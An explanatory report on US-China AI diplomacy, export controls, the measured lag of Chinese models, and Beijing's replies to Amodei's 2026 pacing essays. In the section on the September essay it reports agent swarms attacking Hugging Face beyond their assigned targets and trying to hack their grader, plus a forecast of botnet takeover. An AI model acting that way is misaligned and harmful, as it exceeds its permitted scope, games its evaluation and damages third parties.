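# Whether China would join a pause or voluntary cooperation on frontier AI: official responses, cyber operations and chip controls

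## What China is being asked to join, and where it stands in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. American and Chinese companies make the strongest of these models. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, both governments see the technology as a strategic advantage and face the risk that an autonomous system sets off a cyberattack or disrupts infrastructure in a way neither intended.

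On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, eventually together with China. Two days later, China's foreign ministry responded by speaking of "fearmongering", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the two governments had set up an AI dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. After a presidential summit later that month, they agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing thus rejected a slowdown and accepted talks within two weeks. These responses are easier to reconcile when the different forms of "cooperation on AI" are considered separately, because some demand far more of a country than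 others.

### Six commitments, from cheap to costly

Talks are the least demanding option. A government sends officials and gives up little except some control of the agenda. The commitment is voluntary, and companies don't have to do anything. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risks is the "low-hanging fruit". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

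Incident notification commits each government to telling the other when an AI system has caused, or is about to cause, serious harm. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, that the two would have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on, and that technical staff would have to run the hotline. Governments could make this commitment voluntarily, but they would probably have to make company reporting mandatory. They would also give up some secrecy, since a government would be admitting to a rival that it had lost control of a system on its territory. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing argued in The Straits Times that the two sides can start without strategic trust, as long as they acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. Earlier hotlines have not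 always worked, though. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Shared testing methods reach further into the companies' work. Governments would agree on how to measure, for example, a model's ability to break into a network, and might run the tests together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports such a joint test of a Chinese model by the British and American governments' testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Testing jointly with China is harder, because test questions lose much of their value once developers have seen them, and a cyber test reveals some of what the tester knows about attacks. Agencies can share methods without any new law, but companies have to take part if the tests cover unreleased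 models.

A red line prohibits a specific AI capability, behaviour or use, however fast AI development proceeds. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures and scientists called for international red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms", and that same week China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the UN Security Council that AI must remain under human control, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. A state can declare a red line voluntarily, and a vague one barely constrains it. An enforced red line removes an option that the state's own army or intelligence service might want, and it binds companies too.

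Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes two policies that are often confused. One limits the inputs or methods of development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. The other makes companies hold finished models back for safety tests, which delays public release but doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, and so isn't pacing. Limits on automated research target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Companies can pace voluntarily, but a company that slows alone loses ground to its competitors, so governments would probably have to enforce pacing. Pacing has a further drawback for Beijing, because a country that slows down while behind gives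 up part of its chance to catch up. Amodei considers the same trade-off from the American side, arguing in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

A pause stops the training or release of models above some level, for a set time or until a condition is met. One company can pause by choice, but a national pause has to cover every developer near that level, including state laboratories, and would be unlikely to last without legal force. The number of firms therefore matters. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier firms with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. A pause also keeps the current ranking in place, which suits the leader better than the follower.

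### What a frontier model takes to build

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, comes mainly from advanced chips in data centres. Researchers measure it by counting arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative. It puts the training of Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at 5.8 × 10²⁴, or roughly an eleventh as many. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the United States' total AI computing power at about 16 times China's.

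The second need is data, which includes huge quantities of text and code and, increasingly, practice tasks on which a model can learn by trial and error. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each piece of text) has grown about threefold a year among open models since 2022. A developer can also train on the outputs of someone else's stronger model, which is called distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, for everything a laboratory saves by staying a few months behind the leader, including by using efficiency tricks that others have already proven. Governments that want to keep outputs and ideas within their borders will find it hard because both spread easily.

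China has plenty of AI talent. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree there, and a growing number of them stay to work. The US government can refuse visas or bar its own citizens from certain jobs, but it cannot shrink the pool of researchers inside China, and turning researchers away may enlarge it.

Training a model requires a large, steady power supply because each run keeps thousands of chips and their cooling systems going for weeks or months. That power comes from the local grid, which foreign governments do not control. The United States partly depends on China for power equipment. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China says private Chinese firms dominate in the best lithium-ion batteries, and he names AI data centres as one possible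 use for them in the United States.

That leaves compute as the part a foreign government can restrict. Very few companies can make advanced chips, most of them in the United States or in countries that work closely with it, and customs officers can stop shipments. China still gets around some of the restrictions. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei's essay urged Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Beijing has also caused some of the shortage itself. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's forum after the May 2026 summit that Chinese officials had deliberately delayed purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip, which Washington had cleared for sale, because they feared deeper dependence on American technology.

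### How far behind China is

Most leading Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and change them, and nobody can recall them. The top American models are mostly closed. The measured lag between open and closed models is therefore a rough proxy for the lag between China and the United States.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best models of any kind. It compared them using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model must score strictly higher. Epoch expects its method to understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests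 and leading closed laboratories don't always release their strongest work.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. It estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, matched American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network attack result as weaker evidence because it rests on few simulations.

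Later cyber results don't show the gap closing. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, but it never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to write working exploits. The strongest models did so about 20 times. In October, Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open model on its cyber index.

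Much of the disagreement about how far Chinese models trail the frontier depends on who chooses the tests. In May 2026 CAISI, the American testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields, but the model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI's set includes tests that developers can't have trained on, and the agency fixed the set before it saw results. The gap also varies by field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the Chinese model matches an American model released six months earlier overall, but is four months behind on cyber. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

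CAISI is a US government body, so its comparisons of US and Chinese models should be read with some care. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, also criticises both CAISI and Epoch for testing models in a standard set-up without the coding tools the models were trained to use. That could distort the comparison, though it isn't clear which side it would favour.

Some Chinese accounts give the gap as a small percentage of performance rather than a lag in months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đang thu hẹp khoảng cách về AI với Mỹ* attributes the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence and says it was about 15 percent at the start of the year. A small percentage and a lag of months can describe the same gap. Epoch's four-month lag in May,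 for example, was a difference of 8 points when the top model scored about 159, or about 5 percent. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua estimates the lag at two to three months. His colleague Tang Jie says that China still has to catch up in advanced chips and basic AI architectures.

Some Americans also think the race is level. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report on Kimi K3 "China has caught up in frontier AI". The model trailed only the two newest American releases on one commercial index, but its cyber results make the claim hard to accept for all capabilities. The trade press has since shifted towards describing China as behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might reach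 nine months.

Independent measurements for 2026 suggest that Chinese laboratories are four to eight months behind American ones, with private tests tending towards the upper end. ChinaTalk estimates a lag of six to seven months, but says it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones. If that is roughly right, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, whether or not Beijing signed an agreement.

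### Who speaks for China

Beijing publishes no ranking of those who speak for it on AI, so readers have to weigh their statements by what each speaker can decide. Xi Jinping's words and the official summaries of leaders' meetings, known as readouts, carry the most weight because ministries and regulators take their direction from them, but they are also the vaguest. Officials with a negotiating mandate come close behind. He Lifeng, who leads on economic policy, met Bessent in New York before the dialogue was announced, and his involvement is better evidence of Beijing's intentions than the sharp language of the week before.

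The foreign ministry states China's official position, often in reply to a journalist, as its spokesperson Guo Jiakun did when asked about Amodei's essay, but it doesn't supervise AI companies. The commerce ministry has policy tools of its own, including China's export controls, so its statements on chips and distillation can come before action. In September the ministry rejected American accusations of malicious distillation as groundless and accused Washington of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", KPBS reported.

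The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, communicates mainly by issuing rules that bind companies offering AI services to the public. These rules are better evidence of what Beijing will make its firms do than any press conference. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage. Its warnings carry weight on foreign threats and access to data, but it has an institutional interest in finding danger abroad. Lee describes a contest in Beijing between "security hawks" and "development boosters", and a statement from one agency may be an attempt to influence that contest.

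People's Daily is the organ of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and its authoritative commentaries can signal the leadership's view. Global Times, which belongs to the same group, is more strident, and what it prints doesn't commit the government. Its editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Scientists and scholars at state universities, such as Zhang and Sun, often know official thinking and can suggest an idea that a ministry isn't ready to endorse, but they can't make promises on the state's behalf. Companies can speak for their own training runs and releases, within the limits regulators set, so a Chinese laboratory's support for caution is only weak evidence of the state's position.

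## The September 2026 call to slow down and Beijing's answer

Dario Amodei thought a pause on AI made little sense when campaigners first called for one in 2023. The models of the time could hardly act on their own, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likens working on their safety to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, he writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm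 with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Three steps, with China in the last one

In the first step of Amodei's plan, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how models are trained and how the finished models behave. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

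The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. After that, the United States and its allies would coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" and with close attention to verification. He says the steps don't have to happen strictly in this order. He also says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, so the proposal Beijing rejected in September was not for a pause.

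Amodei's essay describes China as "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities" and says global pacing will require its cooperation, KPBS reports. According to The Indian Express, he suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release (alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend). A more ambitious deal could include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which both countries would have to accept. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

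These limits would apply to both countries, but Amodei also wants Washington to take one-sided measures in the meantime. He asks it not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, to crack down on chip smuggling, and to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export controls by renting chips in data centres abroad. He also wants measures against unauthorised distillation, and for American companies to guard their model weights against theft. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting democracies to have a lead "as large as possible".

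### Why the lead comes before the negotiation

The order follows from Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. By his own figures, that lead is too short. He writes in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In November he put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news coverage. A country that is nine months ahead cannot take an extra two years for safety and stay in front unless it extends its lead or the other side slows down too.

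Amodei wants to do both, but to widen the lead first. According to the Indian Express, he argues that widening it over the next three to five years could give the two sides more room to negotiate limits later. An earlier Anthropic paper, on AI leadership in 2028, explains why the company expects restrictions to widen the lead. It says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but are held back by a shortage of compute, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. On this account, closing the loopholes and stopping the distillation should widen the gap.

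The plan's dates don't fit together well. Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm could exist in six to twelve months, but the lead he wants for a stronger negotiating position may take three to five years to build. He partly answers this by saying that the steps can overlap and that narrow agreements could come early. But the chip restrictions make even those agreements harder to get, because a government that has just lost its access to chips has less reason to sign.

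If Chinese laboratories slow down when American ones do, as ChinaTalk expects, the United States could slow down by more than its measured lead and still stay ahead. This argument weakens the case for requiring a wider lead before slowing down. There is still a case for export controls, because China's shortage of chips is one reason ChinaTalk expects the lead to survive.

### What Beijing said, and who said it

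The first Chinese reply came on Sunday 13 September, the day after the essay, in a Global Times editorial published in English as *Targeting China's AI*. The editorial describes the essay as a statement about safety with a "hidden agenda". It says Amodei would first choke off China to widen the technology gap, then offer Beijing conditional talks on slowing down. As proof, it cites the ban on selling chips and chipmaking equipment, the crackdown on distillation, and tighter security against the theft of model weights. It links the plan to Pax Silica, a Washington-led initiative that it says seeks to exclude China.

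That is a mostly accurate description of what Amodei wants from Washington. But the editorial leaves out what he would propose afterwards, including the ban on help with biological weapons and the shared limit on recursive self-improvement. It also leaves out the commitments he asks of American companies and Anthropic's agreement to let outsiders inspect its work.

On the same Sunday, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on AI. KPBS, which identifies him only as a top security official, reports that he accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere. Chen outranks everyone else who spoke that week, but his essay is weak evidence of Beijing's response to Amodei's proposal. Ministers seldom write and clear an article in a day, so he may well have finished it before Amodei published. The essay is better read as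 his ministry's standing view that the danger from AI comes largely from foreign countries with more advanced AI.

Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry gave the official reply on Monday 14 September. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest, and he called on all parties to work together on AI. In this short statement, he did not say whether China would slow down on these or any other terms.

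Stan's report that day names the commerce ministry, instead of the foreign ministry, as the one responding to Amodei's essay. KPBS reports that the commerce ministry was responding to a joint advisory issued the week before by the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, and the ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), from a Paraguayan newspaper, also reports Beijing's charge of a "double standard" as a response to the distillation claims. The commerce ministry may have commented on both the essay and the advisory, but the KPBS account is more detailed and names the speaker on each subject, so the foreign ministry's statement is safer to treat as China's official answer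 to Amodei. The difference matters because a reply from the commerce ministry would have looked more like a warning of retaliation.

ABC Color points out that the editorial repeats Beijing's usual answer to foreign criticism of its military spending, which is that China's development threatens nobody and that Washington wants to hold it back. Some of the September language would therefore probably have been much the same whatever Amodei had written about safety.

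### Exaggerated, insincere or unequal

The Chinese replies combine complaints that the danger is exaggerated, that Amodei doesn't mean what he says, and that his terms are unfair. These need different answers, because any of them could be right even if the others are wrong.

KPBS presents Guo's "fearmongering" remark as a response to Amodei's warnings about China, so it need not mean that Guo denies AI is dangerous. The Global Times editorial accepts much of the safety argument. It says that rapid progress has brought security risks and "the danger of technological runaway", and calls these challenges for all of humanity. It objects that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely. The newspaper offers no evidence for that claim, but it isn't absurd, since laboratories that are cut off from each other may have to learn the same lessons from separate accidents.

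Amodei's evidence for the danger is uneven. The attack on Hugging Face happened, and he says that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worries that such incidents could lead to a swarm taking over the internet within a year. That is a forecast, and it is reasonable to doubt its timing while accepting that the attack happened.

Amodei's claims about China are easier to attack. He writes that Chinese projects would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. The American education writer Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts this claim more than he demonstrates it. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and engineers, which a better model doesn't supply. Bauschard also points out that Amodei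 fears AI systems will escape human control, yet assumes when he discusses China that they will obey whichever state builds them. Amodei also says that American companies are "carefully preventing" the alignment risks that Chinese projects would run, but this is hard to reconcile with his essay, which he wrote because a swarm of American agents had got out of hand.

Amodei states his views on China openly, so the charge of insincerity is wrong to suggest that he invented a safety scare in September to disguise them. He says that a coordinated slowdown would protect safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz, an American critic, accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War, which is close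 to what Global Times said. Anthropic's earlier paper made the same case for restricting compute.

Amodei's motives look mixed. He runs a company that sells the product he is worried about. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published the essay, and safety rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply with them. But Anthropic was also the first to promise to admit outside evaluators, which is a concession, though how large a one depends on how the company keeps the promise. In December the newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reported that the laboratories were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property.

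The complaint about unequal terms is the strongest of the three. Amodei's plan would restrict China at once and limit both countries only later, if at all. Some of the measures are fairer than others. An American company that protects its weights from theft takes nothing China has a right to, and enforcing existing rules against smuggling is different from adding new ones. The ban on chips and equipment is less fair because its purpose is to keep Chinese laboratories behind, and an agreement to slow down from that position would keep them there.

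Peter Salib, a law professor, accepts the Chinese point but still favors pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Washington could bargain with such restrictions because it would lift them in return for Chinese restraint. Amodei's restrictions, by contrast, are meant to keep the US lead as large as possible. Lifting them would defeat that purpose, so Beijing has nothing to gain by offering restraint in exchange.

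A widening gap could itself be dangerous, although Amodei treats the American lead as a safety margin. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to AI that matches human abilities, Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became permanent.

In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He suggests building on vulnerabilities that both sides recognise, and cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Amodei mentions in the essay. That precedent doesn't fit well with the order of steps Amodei proposes. The talks opened in 1969, when the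 Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based long-range missiles, and neither side was asked to accept a permanent disadvantage first.

Unfair terms don't reduce the danger, though. If Amodei is right about what a more capable swarm could do, it would spread over the same internet whether it came from San Francisco or Hangzhou, and China's networks would be exposed along with everyone else's. Beijing could refuse the chip restrictions, call the author a cold warrior, and still want an agreement on testing or biological weapons for its own protection. The foreign ministry's statement is compatible with that position. Global Times is less open to it, concluding that the attempt to "control the pace" has "lost all meaning", but that conclusion is about a plan that excludes China.

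### Washington had not offered a slowdown

The American government had not made China an offer, although reports of the exchange can give the impression that China turned one down. Amodei runs a private company. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, but President Donald Trump rejected the idea at about the same time as Beijing did.

Trump made the plainest claim that week that the danger was exaggerated. On Sunday 13 September, he said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". On Monday he called the push for his administration to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead, KPBS reports.

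Other senior Republicans made similar arguments. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on Tuesday that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they build but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Amodei had written in his essay that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead.

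Amodei and the administration were closer on China than their quarrel suggests, though he wanted, if anything, tougher measures. NDTV's report on Trump's options says the president kept the controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China others, such as Nvidia's H200. His administration had held back from harsher action against smuggling in Southeast Asia and had not sanctioned Chinese companies for systematic distillation. This was partly because of China's hold on rare earths, metals that American weapons makers and other manufacturers need. The proposal before Beijing called for tighter restrictions than American policy did, and for a slowdown that Trump had dismissed.

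*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in Global Times on 16 September, quotes Chinese experts who say that the two American camps share the aim of containing China and preserving American dominance. This is too simple, because the camps disagree about whether American companies should accept limits, which is the part of the argument that matters most for safety. But the experts are right that nobody prominent on either side was proposing to give up the American lead, and a Chinese official reading the debate would find little reason to expect a slowdown on equal terms.

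The same official would also have good reason not to offer a slowdown, because Trump was promising to win and his government had no intention of matching a Chinese concession. China's refusal in September is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer a formal American proposal with limits on both sides. The two governments were already preparing to discuss frontier AI risks that month, and the talks went ahead despite the insults.

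### From a plea to a proposed law

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with a second essay, aimed mainly at the US Congress. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes five principles for frontier companies that Amodei wants written into law. They include audited risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but the new idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Under the limit, a company that has trained a model more capable than any before it would have to wait and study the model before using it in research on the next one. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Human researchers and older models could keep working during the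 wait, so a 90-day wait should delay progress by less than 90 days. It would still slow companies down at the current pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so a 60-day wait on the first would have ended after the last was released.

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, for its next Claude by at least six weeks, from November to January. It put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is between about a ninth and a quarter of his estimate of the lead over China. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than anything in the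 September essay, because Anthropic is giving up time against its rivals. It did not win over the company's critics. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules aimed at the largest laboratories let the incumbents write them and keep everyone else out. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the restraint to do the company serious harm.

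The second essay discusses China less, mostly as a reason not to go further. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". thezvi reports that Amodei answers worries about Chinese competition by saying that there are other ways to hold China back and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He backs three bills on chips, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

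Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, criticises Amodei's essay for saying so little about international coordination in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Like Amodei, he treats the American lead over China as the time available for slowing down, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably can't do it alone. He wants the country to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

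Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei is about how long the safety work will take. If a year is enough, the United States might be able to finish the work while it is still ahead, and China's consent would be useful but not essential. If it takes five or ten years, no plausible set of chip controls would preserve the US lead for long enough, and an agreement with Beijing becomes necessary. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei hasn't answered, so Beijing can't tell whether he opposes any pause or only a unilateral one.

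The proposed waiting period could also change what Washington can offer. In his September essay, Amodei named a limit on recursive self-improvement that the two countries might one day agree on. If Congress imposed such a limit on American companies first, American negotiators could ask China to match a rule those companies already followed, which would address part of the complaint about unequal terms. The chip bills Amodei supports in the same essay would make the rest of that complaint harder to address.

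## The US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The US–China government talks on AI began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and they are probably where Washington would offer Beijing matching limits, if it ever does. Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and finds no substantive agreement in what the two sides published afterwards.

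MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the make-up of the delegations and want each country to send both senior officials and technical experts. The Biden administration never held a second round. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wrote in September 2026 that it was remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

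### Two nuclear decisions in 2024

In July 2024, two months after Geneva, China suspended its talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023. China's foreign ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which were unrelated to the subject of the talks but which it said had spoiled the political atmosphere.

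Four months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. It is the closest they have come to a shared red line on AI, though they didn't define "control" or arrange for anyone to verify it. The commitment required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch its missiles. China agreed to this principle while refusing to negotiate about its nuclear arsenal.

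### Beijing, May 2026

The next agreement came when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry announced on 19 May that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda for the talks. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), Trump also invited Xi to visit Washington in the autumn, and the two countries promised to support each other's summits, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in China and the G20 in the United States.

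Beijing had a new reason to talk after Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. Lizzi Lee, writing in DigiChina's forum, says Chinese officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American companies would build such tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Lee sees Beijing as having its own interest in rules on misuse, cyber escalation and crisis communication, whether or not it trusts Amodei or the White House. That interest doesn't extend to slowing AI development, because Lee says Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead.

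The leaders also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and both governments have since placed their AI talks under that heading. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, finds from the two readouts that the governments mean different things by it. Washington presented it as a set of commercial deals and a way to keep competition manageable. For Foreign Minister Wang Yi, stability also required respect for China's "core interests", Taiwan above all, while the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. Beijing could therefore treat a dispute over Taiwan as a breach of the relationship on which the AI talks depend, even if Washington saw no connection between the dispute and that relationship.

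In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that US and Chinese officials planned to meet before Xi's visit. On 25 August, Chinese officials and scholars held a semi-official dialogue in Beijing with American participants, including the Asia Society. AI was on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

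### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, 28 months after Geneva. According to a commerce ministry statement carried by Global Times, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up the AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, which they lead. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard diplomatic wording for a meeting without open conflict.

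Diplomats and security officials conducted the Geneva talks. The new arrangement assigns AI to two men who have access to their presidents and can make agreements hold, but who also negotiate over tariffs and chips. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended limiting the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and excluding export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. That separation is harder to maintain when the same negotiators handle all these issues.

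Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two sides could continue the dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China's State Council released its text the next day. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both texts, which are nearly the same.

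| | White House fact sheet | State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
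| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

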